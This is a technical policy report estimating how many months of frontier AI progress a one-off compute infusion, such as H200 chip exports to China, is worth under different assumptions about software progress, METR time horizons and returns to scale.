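# How assumed returns to scale change the capability value of a compute infusion

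## Turning extra chips into months of progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers train and run their models on large numbers of specialised chips. The computing power of those chips, or compute, is one of the main things that determine how capable a model can become. A compute infusion is a sudden, one-off increase in compute. For example, a developer or a whole country may have several times as much compute soon after a government relaxes an export rule or a company signs a large cloud contract.

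Analysts often state the value of an infusion in months of progress, meaning the time the leading developers (the frontier) would take, at their own pace, to make the same capability gain. A shipment of chips worth six months improves the recipient's models by as much as the frontier's models improve in half a year. People who debate AI policy already use this unit. For instance, Kyle Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American ones in written testimony to the US House select committee on China.

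To express a delivery of chips as months of progress, an analyst counts the chips, works out how much usable compute they provide, compares that with what the recipient had before (the compute multiple), estimates the capability gain, and converts the gain into months.

### What developers use compute for

Compute has four main uses. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards it for success. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, and a model uses more compute when it reasons at length about a task than when it answers at once. Research compute goes to experiments that improve the algorithms.

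In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) of the research institute Epoch AI estimated that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. The shares at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. The rest went to such things as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. R&D is itself only part of a developer's compute use. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Since "training compute" usually means the final run alone, as it does for Epoch AI, a company's training compute is a small fraction of its total compute.

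### Orders of magnitude and effective compute

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A large training run takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> of them, so it is easier to talk in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A 100x increase is two orders of magnitude, and a 4x increase is about 0.6, the base-10 logarithm of 4. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

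Besides adding hardware, developers learn to do more with the same chips. Software progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and it comes from better algorithms and data. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the software uses it. If efficiency triples in a year, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP produces as good a model as a run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have with the previous year's methods, so its effective compute is 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on the previous year's scale.

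The usual figure for software progress is about 3x a year. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a statistical model relating prediction error to model size, training data and publication date. The compute required for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months comes to 2.8x a year, which most writers round to 3x. The estimate covers pretraining only, and some later ones are much higher. One Epoch AI author's best guess is 10x, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16x–60x.

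### The time horizon as a measure of capability

Effective compute measures the input to a model. Many analysts describe the resulting capability using the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from a second to 30 hours. One task of about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to greatly speed up a program that tests trading strategies. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, then had each AI model attempt every task about eight times. For each model they fitted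 a curve of success rate against the logarithm of human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50 per cent. For OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, it was about 110 minutes. That is how long the tasks take people, not how long o3 works, and o3 does not necessarily complete every shorter task. Horizons at 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter.

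From 2019 to 2025, the frontier's 50% time horizon doubled about every 207 days, but doublings are not quite equal steps. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are 10x increases.

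Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect the two kinds of measure in one line:

Y = F(A × C)

Capability, measured by the time horizon Y, is some function F of effective compute A × C, where C is training compute and A is the software multiplier. An infusion raises C, and the shape of F determines how much Y rises.

### From chips delivered to a compute multiple

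Chips differ in computing power, so analysts convert them into a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, uses the typical method of dividing a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's. By this measure, Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, is worth about 0.15 H100-equivalents, although its large memory bandwidth arguably makes it better than the H100 at running finished models.

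Peak ratings also overstate what a developer gets in practice, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while they wait for data. For their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assumed that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 per cent of the peak rate, and RL less. Epoch AI cautions that the rated performance of Huawei's chips, now the leading source of AI computing power in China, may not reflect how they perform in real use.

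Utilisation doesn't affect the compute multiple if the old and new chips run at the same fraction of their peak, but it can matter a good deal if they don't. For example, a hypothetical developer might have 100,000 H100-equivalents of domestic chips running at 20 per cent of peak and receive another 300,000 running at 30 per cent. Its rated compute would rise 4x, but its usable compute would rise 5.5x, from 20,000 to 110,000 H100-equivalents.

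The compute multiple, m, is compute after the infusion divided by compute before it, so a rise of 250 per cent is a multiple of 3.5x, not 2.5x. The larger difficulty is deciding whose compute to use as the baseline.

The US rule of January 2026 on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China shows how much estimates can differ. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that the rule allows about 890,000 chips, enough to raise China's total processing power by over 250 per cent against a projected 2026 baseline, or to at least 3.5 times that baseline. The Institute for Progress estimated up to one million chips, about four times what China could manufacture in the year, so adding them to domestic production would multiply the year's new supply by about five.

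The increase is far smaller when measured against China's national stock of chips. ChinaTalk's median estimate of that stock is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, so 890,000 of them would raise the stock by about a third, to about 1.3 times its size. The IAPS baseline evidently cannot be a stock of this kind, because 890,000 chips would be a 250 per cent increase only on a base of about 360,000. That base is an eighth of ChinaTalk's total and close to a year's domestic output.

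One developer's largest training run is a much smaller base still. Suppose a developer used 20,000 H100-equivalents for its largest run so far, and an infusion lets it use 200,000 on the next one for the same number of days. Its multiple is 10x, but the extra 180,000 would add only about 6 per cent to ChinaTalk's national total. A single run can grow this much because each developer holds only a fraction of all compute. Epoch AI estimates that even the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than they affect any individual training run.

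To convert extra chips into months of progress, the compute multiple and the annual growth rate must measure the same quantity. The growth rate of 5x a year describes the training compute of individual frontier models, so it can be used with a multiple of national compute stock only if the recipient's largest training runs grow in the same proportion as the stock.

### Two routes to months

The input route stays with compute throughout. The frontier's effective compute grows by a factor g each year, so after t years it has grown by g<sup>t</sup>. The infusion is worth the time at which g<sup>t</sup> equals m, which gives:

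months = 12 × log(m) ÷ log(g)

With training compute growing about 5x a year and software progress of about 3x, g is 5 × 3 = 15, or 1.18 orders of magnitude a year. A 4x infusion is 0.60 orders of magnitude, which equals 0.60 ÷ 1.18 = 0.51 years of progress, or about 6 months. A 10x infusion is one order of magnitude, which equals 1 ÷ 1.18 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. The 10x infusion provides 2.5 times as much compute as the 4x infusion but only about 1.7 times as many months of progress, because the formula uses logarithms. This report uses 4x and 10x as its standard cases.

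Software progress appears in the denominator because the frontier gains from it every year, whereas the infusion supplies only hardware. If the denominator included only compute growth, at 5x a year, the 10x infusion would be worth about 17 months. The calculation also assumes that the whole infusion goes into training and that the recipient's software does not improve when the chips arrive.

Other estimates of annual growth in effective compute are similar, though they combine different growth rates for compute and algorithms. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses around 15x a year. Redwood's earlier post, *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), multiplies 3.5x for compute by 4.5x for algorithms to get 16x. The formula uses only the product, so the resulting number of months barely changes.

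The choice of base, by contrast, directly changes the estimate in months. The H200 exports are worth about one month of progress as a 1.3x multiple of China's national stock, between five and six months as the 3.5x multiple that follows from the IAPS brief, and about seven months as a 5x multiple of the year's new supply (arithmetic).

The output route starts from capability. It divides the capability gain from the infusion by the frontier's capability gain per year:

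months = 12 × capability gain ÷ frontier gain per year

The conversion works with any measure of capability, as long as the gain and the rate of progress both use it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the frontier's rise at 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. A hypothetical infusion that added 7 points to the recipient's best model would be worth 6 months. The time horizon grows exponentially, so the natural unit is a doubling. A hypothetical infusion that raised a developer's best model from a one-hour horizon to a two-hour one would be worth just under 7 months at the 207-day doubling time.

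Unlike the input route, the output route requires an estimate of how much capability the extra compute adds. This is the function F in Whitfill and colleagues' equation, which must be measured or assumed.

### What a figure in months leaves out

Months are a convenient unit because they put different measures on one scale. FLOP and benchmark scores mean little to a legislator, but "half a year behind" is easy to grasp and to compare with the gaps people already talk about.

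However, how much capability a month of progress represents depends on the frontier's pace at the time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days using only models from 2024, and at that pace the same gain from one hour to two hours equals less than 5 months. The figure also excludes the time between the arrival of chips and the release of a model trained on them.

A figure in months measures how good the best model is, not how many copies of it can run. The same compute could go to quality, speed or quantity. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which describes itself as speculative, suggests one possible split for AIs that already match top human experts. Each tenfold increase in effective compute might yield three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast, along with a large step up in skill. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes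 an estimate that the memory on AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. On the IAPS figures, the Chinese developer DeepSeek could in theory serve over 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s, even if its best model got no better.

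## When the shape of the compute curve does not affect the months

In one common case, the output route does not need F. If the recipient and the frontier move along the same rising curve, its shape cancels out and both routes give the same number of months.

### How the curve drops out

Let X be effective compute, A × C, so that capability is Y = F(X). Suppose F is strictly increasing, so more effective compute always gives more capability. The frontier's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. An infusion of m raises the recipient's effective compute from X to mX and its capability from F(X) to F(mX).

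The infusion is worth the time the frontier takes to get from F(X) to F(mX). Since F is strictly rising, each level of capability corresponds to only one amount of effective compute. The frontier therefore has capability F(X) when its effective compute is X, and capability F(mX) when its effective compute is mX. Between those two moments its effective compute grows m-fold. If that takes T years, then:

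g<sup>T</sup> = m, so T = log(m) ÷ log(g)

This is the formula of the input route, and F does not appear in it.

An equation in Whitfill and colleagues leads to the same result. They assume only that F is smooth enough to have a slope at every point, and derive:

growth rate of Y = exponent × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

The exponent is the percentage change in the time horizon for each one per cent change in compute. The same exponent scales both the gain from a small infusion and the frontier's yearly gain, so it cancels when an analyst divides the first by the second.

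Suppose a recipient scores 100 points on some capability index and the frontier's effective compute grows 15x a year (g = 15). Suppose also that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points on a straight curve, while on a bending curve the next tenfold increase adds 5 points, the one after it 2.5, and so on. A 10x infusion takes the recipient to 110 points on the straight curve and 105 on the bending one. On either curve, the frontier also needed ten times as much effective compute to get from 100 points to that score, which took about 10 months. A 4x infusion adds 6.0 points on the straight curve and 3.4 on the bending one, and is worth 6.1 months on both. An S-shaped curve would give the same months.

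The two recipients end up with quite different models, though, because the 10x infusion adds twice as many points on the straight curve as on the bending one. Anyone who wants to know how much better the models become, or whether they can do a particular dangerous task, still needs to know the shape of the curve.

### When the shape matters again

The cancellation requires measuring the frontier's pace over the same stretch of the curve that the recipient crosses. Suppose the frontier is now at 105 points on the bending curve, with 10x the recipient's effective compute. Over the coming year, its effective compute will grow 15x but its score will rise by only 2.8 points. Dividing the recipient's 5-point gain by this pace gives 21 months, although the frontier took only 10 months to make the same gain. On a straight curve, using the current pace gives the right answer because the pace is the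 same everywhere.

A similar mismatch arises when the exponent and the frontier's pace come from different sets of models. Whitfill and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.45 within two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. With that exponent, a 10x infusion multiplies the time horizon by 2.8, or about 1.5 doublings. This equals about 10 months of progress if the frontier's horizon doubles every 207 days, and about 7 months if it doubles every 143 days. The exponent no longer cancels, so if it is a third too high, the result is also a third too high.

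Combining the two numbers also implies a rate of software progress, even if the analyst does not state one. Whitfill and colleagues estimate this rate by attributing to software all growth in the horizon that compute does not explain, and get about 3.5x a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 2x to 37x. The faster doubling time of 143 days would imply that effective compute grows about 49x a year, with about 10x from software on top of 5x from compute.

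The derivation also treats capability as a function of a single quantity. The frontier has recently advanced through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as well as larger pretraining runs, and each of these may have its own exponent. Suppose that pretraining compute and RL compute contribute equally to capability, and that the frontier increases effective compute for both 15x a year. An infusion that raises only one of them tenfold then adds about 5 months of progress, instead of the 10 the formula gives. Epoch AI notes that developers publish too little about their post-training compute to establish a reliable growth trend, so the size of this correction is unknown.

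### Recipients on a different curve

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. If a recipient needs 61 times as much at every level of capability, its effective compute is 61 times smaller, but an infusion still multiplies it by m. The gap affects how far behind the recipient is, but not how many months the infusion is worth.

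Shape matters if the disadvantage changes with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models of two designs, the transformer, on which current models are based, and the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder level, so the two designs' curves have different slopes. If a recipient's curve were three-quarters as steep as the leader's, a 10x infusion would be worth under 8 months.

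No leading developer still uses LSTMs, and the same experiments suggest that slopes differ much less among transformers. A transformer without the main design changes made since 2017 improved with compute at nearly the same rate as a modern one. However, the models had at most 29 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about frontier training runs. The experiments also did not cover RL.

### Flat stretches and unknown territory

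If F were flat between X and mX, the infusion would add no capability, but the formula would still give 10 months for a 10x infusion, because frontier compute would have taken that long to grow from X to mX. This cannot happen if F is strictly rising.

A benchmark can also show a flat stretch where the underlying capability is not flat. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1 and o3, which would both score near the maximum on WinoGrande, an early test of common sense. On that test alone, the difference in compute between the two models would seem to have added no capability. The paper addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale.

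The calculation becomes a forecast when an infusion takes the recipient past the frontier. Suppose a recipient with a quarter of the leader's effective compute receives a 10x infusion. The first 4x brings it level with the leader, a gain that took the frontier about 6 months. The remaining 2.5x leads to models that nobody has trained. It is worth another 4 months if the frontier keeps growing 15x a year, but about 8 months if growth slows to 4x a year. Slower growth is plausible, because OpenAI's own spending projections, which Whitfill and colleagues use, show its compute growing more slowly from about 2028.

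### How fast the frontier moves

When F cancels, the estimate depends on the compute multiple and the frontier rate, g. Within g, the growth of training compute is far more certain than software progress. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 5x a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 4x to 6x. If software progress is 3x a year, a 4x infusion is worth 6.7 months at the low end of that interval and 5.8 months at the high end.

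Ho and colleagues derived the usual figure of 3x a year from a scaling law, a formula in which prediction error falls as the model and its training data grow. They assumed that the "effective" size of both grows exponentially with publication date, and fitted the growth rate. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, their estimate implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute, though they caution that they never observed a saving that large directly.

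Their model also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this distorts the result because the firms with the largest datasets also tend to have the best algorithms. The software rate is calculated by dividing by the return to extra data, and Whitfill thinks the fitted return, about 0.04, is too low, so the estimated rate is too high. A first-pass correction slows software progress about ninefold in logarithmic terms, to about 1.12x a year.

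Ho, Denain and colleagues used more recent models and a broader measure of capability. They describe capability as k × log(training compute) + b, where k is the slope of the curve and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in one generation share algorithms and data but differ in compute. The average slope was 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, the same gain that a sixfold increase in compute would have produced, so their central estimate of software progress is 6x a year.

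That estimate is fragile because it rests on only twelve Llama models. The Llama 2 slope gives 4x a year, the flatter Llama 3.1 slope gives 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. Tracking the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable ones raised the central figure to 9x.

The slope cancels out of the formula but still affects the months through g, the estimate of software progress. If the curve is flatter, less of the frontier's past gains can be attributed to compute and more must be attributed to software, so g rises and the months fall. The frontier's capability on this scale grew by 0.55 units a year. At that pace, a 10x infusion works out to about 10 months of progress with the Llama 2 slope of 0.20 and about 6 months with the Llama 3.1 slope of 0.12.

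### Catch-up progress is a different quantity

MIRI's much higher range, 16x to 60x a year, describes catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, MIRI finds the least compute anyone had used to reach that score by each date and fits a line to the decline. The median decline is 16x a year and a weighted average is about 60x, but individual lines range from 2x to 30,000x.

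A reader objected that the result depended on two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The author removed both and got 16x and 44x, compared with an overall estimate of 20x and an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 200x.

Unlike the leaders, developers who are catching up can train on the output of a stronger model, which greatly reduces the compute they need. Epoch AI points out that this technique, called distillation, does not help a developer surpass the capabilities of existing models. Months of progress refer to the leaders' pace, so the catch-up rate is probably too high to use in g and probably gives too few months. The catch-up rate is better suited to other questions. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, for example, quotes a range of 3x to 60x because it is concerned with how soon small, unmonitored clusters could train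 dangerous models.

The table shows what the different estimates imply if training compute grows 5x a year. The months are illustrative arithmetic.

| Software progress per year | Basis | 4x infusion (months) | 10x infusion (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12x | 2012–2023 estimate, corrected for selection bias | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| 3x | Language models, 2012–2023 | 6.1 | 10.2 |
| 6x | Combined benchmarks, Llama slopes | 4.9 | 8.1 |
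| 16x | Catch-up, median | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| 60x | Catch-up, weighted average | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Raising software progress from 3x to 60x a year only about halves the months an infusion is worth. Recent publications mostly favour the lower half of that range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x for algorithmic efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites about 3x for openly available models, based on the falling price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, although prices reflect the cost of running models more than the cost of training them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts total growth in effective compute at 10x a year and calls this conservative. At that rate, a 4x infusion is worth about 7 months and a 10x infusion is worth 12.

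### Software gains that depend on compute

All of these calculations assume that software progress arrives with time and that an infusion of chips cannot supply it. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. When they tested the main design changes on small models, they could explain less than 10x of the 22,000x saving that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They found larger savings only when they extrapolated to more compute. The move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data made up 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured in logarithms, and both changes help more at larger scale.

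If part of software progress comes from using known methods at larger scale, a compute infusion also provides that part and is worth more months. In the extreme case, all measured software progress comes from scale, so the infusion's value in months depends only on how fast compute grows. A 10x infusion would then be worth the 17 months calculated earlier, and a 4x infusion about 10. If half of a 3x yearly software gain came from scale, a 10x infusion works out to about 14 months and a 4x infusion to about 8.

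The extreme case is unlikely. Gundlach and colleagues' result relies on extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI thinks better data is a more convincing explanation for recent capability gains, which came without much growth in training compute. Developers may also adapt their methods to the compute they have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the industry's algorithms favour large training runs partly because developers expected to keep scaling up, and that a developer short of compute might find methods that work better in small runs. Such a developer might gain less from a sudden infusion until it adopted methods suited to larger runs.

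## Steady gains from each tenfold increase in compute

When the shape of the curve does not cancel out, an analyst has to assume one. The simplest assumption is that every tenfold increase in effective compute brings the same improvement, whether a run grows from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup>. On a score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same improvement means the same number of points, so the score is log-linear. The time horizon grows by multiplication, so there it means the same factor each time. A curve of this kind is a power law:

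Y = k × (A × C)<sup>γ</sup>

Here k is a constant and γ is the exponent. If γ is 0.5, for example, 100 times as much effective compute would make the horizon 10 times as long.

### Two steady trends

Whitfill and colleagues give the best-measured version of this assumption. They start from the observation that OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' time horizon each grew at a roughly constant rate between 2018 and 2025. They reconstructed the compute from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's figures.

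The horizon's growth rate equals the exponent times the growth rate of effective compute. If both growth rates are constant, the exponent must be constant too, which is true only of a power law. By the usual figures, the horizon doubles every 207 days, so it grows 3.4x a year, or 0.53 orders of magnitude. Effective compute grows 15x a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude, so the exponent is 0.53 ÷ 1.18, or 0.45.

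Nobody observes software progress directly, so Whitfill and colleagues have to assume that it keeps pace with research compute. If software had sped up while the returns to compute were falling, the horizon could have followed the same straight line. Ruling this out requires comparing models that share the same software.

### Testing the power law within model families

Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes, and the models within a family share nearly the same training methods. If the power law holds, a plot of log horizon against log compute should be a straight line within each family, with the same slope for both.

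Whitfill and colleagues inferred horizons from the models' benchmark scores, and also ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does. This gave 30 data points across about four orders of magnitude of compute. They fitted a single slope to the data and allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. The slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation remaining after accounting for starting levels (a shared-slope R-squared of 0.906).

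The largest models fell a little below the line, and one reason may be how Meta trained Llama. The three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all learned from the same text, so the extra compute went entirely into a bigger model. Extra compute improves a model more when the developer enlarges the model and the data together, and frontier developers have probably come closer to doing this. Whitfill and colleagues therefore used the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula for prediction error, to replace each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same error. This raised the R-squared to 0.949, and the slope of the adjusted line is the exponent of 0.454.

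The recipient of a compute infusion gets the return implied by the exponent only if it can also find more training data. If it trains a bigger model on the data it already has, it should expect a smaller return.

Whitfill and colleagues do not treat the test as decisive. It covers only two model families, and letting the exponent fall with scale fits the points slightly better. Both families date from 2024, before RL took up a large share of training compute.

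There is also a theoretical reason to expect a power law. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a mechanism from Sinha and colleagues. If a task consists of n independent steps and the model fails each one with probability ε, its chance of completing the whole task is (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. The horizon, where that chance is 50 per cent, is about 0.69 ÷ ε steps, so halving the error rate doubles it. Error rates typically fall as a power of compute, so the horizon rises as a power of compute. With an exponent of 0.454, ten times as much compute would cut the error rate from 1 per cent a step to 0.35 per cent, and the horizon would grow from 69 steps to nearly 200.

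Real models fail less regularly than this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed every time on another third. That range includes GPT-5's horizon at the time. If failures came from random slips, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of these tasks. Some tasks evidently need a skill the model lacks, and the mechanism does not explain how much compute it takes to acquire that skill.

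### Why fits across different models mislead

An easier method is to plot horizon against training compute for every model with a known horizon. A 2025 forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, did this with METR's horizons and Epoch AI's compute estimates. The slope was 0.694, so models with ten times as much compute had horizons about five times as long. When the fit included only four GPT models, the slope was 0.509, or a factor of 3.2.

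However, newer models have better algorithms as well as more compute. The post gives the example of Qwen2 72B, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon. A line through models from different years counts gains from software as gains from compute. If compute and software both grow steadily, the slope comes out at:

fitted slope = γ × (1 + software growth ÷ compute growth)

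Software progress of 3x a year is 0.48 orders of magnitude, and compute growth of 5x a year is 0.70. With those rates, an exponent of 0.454 would produce a fitted slope of 0.454 × (1 + 0.48 ÷ 0.70), or about 0.76. The forum post's 0.694 is therefore roughly what we would expect if the true exponent were 0.454. The four GPT models give a figure closer to the within-family exponent, but four points are too few to show that the bias is absent. If their figure were accurate, software progress would be only about 1.2x a year.

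Whitfill and colleagues note that OpenAI's R&D compute and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate. A simple fit to these trends would therefore overstate the exponent, giving a value close to 1, more than double the one they measured within families.

The mistake also inflates the estimate in months. The slope of 0.694 and a doubling time of 207 days would imply that a 10x infusion is worth about 16 months. This is close to the 17 months from leaving software out of the frontier rate, because both calculations count software gains as gains from chips.

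A reader of the forum post pointed out that DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both had substantial RL training, lie above a line drawn through GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Total training compute doesn't show how a developer split it between pretraining and RL, which may bring different returns.

### The two infusions at METR's pace

With the within-family exponent, the output route becomes:

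months = γ × log<sub>2</sub>(m) × doubling time in months

The first two terms give the number of doublings, which is 1.5 for a 10x infusion and 0.9 for a 4x infusion. A full doubling takes about 4.6 times as much compute.

The doubling time depends on the period and the tasks. For version 1.1 of its estimates, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new collection, the estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 to 89.

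Much of that change came from the new mix of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and considers them better overall. Still, a reasonable change of tasks can shorten the estimated doubling time by a fifth.

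Other accounts also put recent growth well above the long-run rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of about four months. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) put growth at about sixfold in the nine months after its original paper, or one doubling every three and a half months.

The table applies the exponent of 0.454 to these rates. Its last two columns show how fast effective compute and software would have to grow to produce each rate, if training compute grows 5x a year. All the figures are illustrative calculations.

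| Doubling time | 4x infusion (months) | 10x infusion (months) | Implied growth in effective compute per year | Implied software progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days (2019 to early 2025) | 6.2 | 10.3 | 15x | 3x |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 3.9 | 6.5 | 70x | 14x |
| 4 months (rounded recent figure) | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100x | 20x |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 2.7 | 4.4 | 520x | 100x |

Only the frontier's pace differs between the rows, not the recipient's gain.

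### Why very long horizons are unreliable

In May 2026, METR added an estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the version 1.1 tasks.

To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. None of its tasks takes people more than 30 hours, and it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

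A handful of tasks can greatly change the measured time horizon of a very strong model. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gave the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut this to about 7 hours, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a few machine-learning research tasks. When METR instead changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though this was a better performance than the real one. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which moved the 50 per cent point to longer tasks.

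Errors like these affect the doubling time less. If every human time in the collection were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-ran METR's analysis with uncertainty about the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The output route uses only the doubling time, so it avoids most of this uncertainty.

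Errors that affect only the strongest models change the slope of the trend in time horizons. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' horizons more than older models', and some recent horizons fell by up to 20 per cent. METR had calculated the 89-day doubling time before this correction, so it is probably slightly too short.

In November 2026 METR released a new version of its plot that, according to Newsroom America, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give METR's account in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure".

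### What could explain hundredfold growth

With an exponent of 0.454, a four-month doubling time implies that effective compute grows about 100x a year and software improves 20x, far above the earlier estimates of 3x and 6x. At least one of the numbers must have changed or never applied to recent frontier models.

The exponent may have risen. If effective compute still grows 15x a year, a four-month doubling time requires an exponent of about 0.77. A 10x infusion would then lengthen the horizon nearly sixfold. It would still be worth 10 months, because the higher exponent raises the recipient's gain as much as the frontier's. A higher exponent is possible because Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 provide little evidence about the return to RL. However, a higher exponent for RL would help only recipients that use the new compute for RL.

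The faster pace may also be temporary. The 2026 post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about 10x a year and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. A developer that spends little on RL can increase that spending very quickly, but only until it becomes a large part of the budget. During the rapid increase, frontier developers are scaling one input much faster than 5x a year, so an ordinary infusion provides fewer months of progress than the long-run trend implies.

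The evidence for faster software progress is more direct but covers only one company. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that share very uncertain.

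If effective compute had been growing 15x a year and scores rise linearly with its logarithm, then scores rising 1.9 times as fast would mean effective compute growing about 170x a year. That is more than enough to account for a four-month doubling time. It also conflicts with the model Whitfill and colleagues use, in which software progress depends only on research compute and AI labour cannot speed it up.

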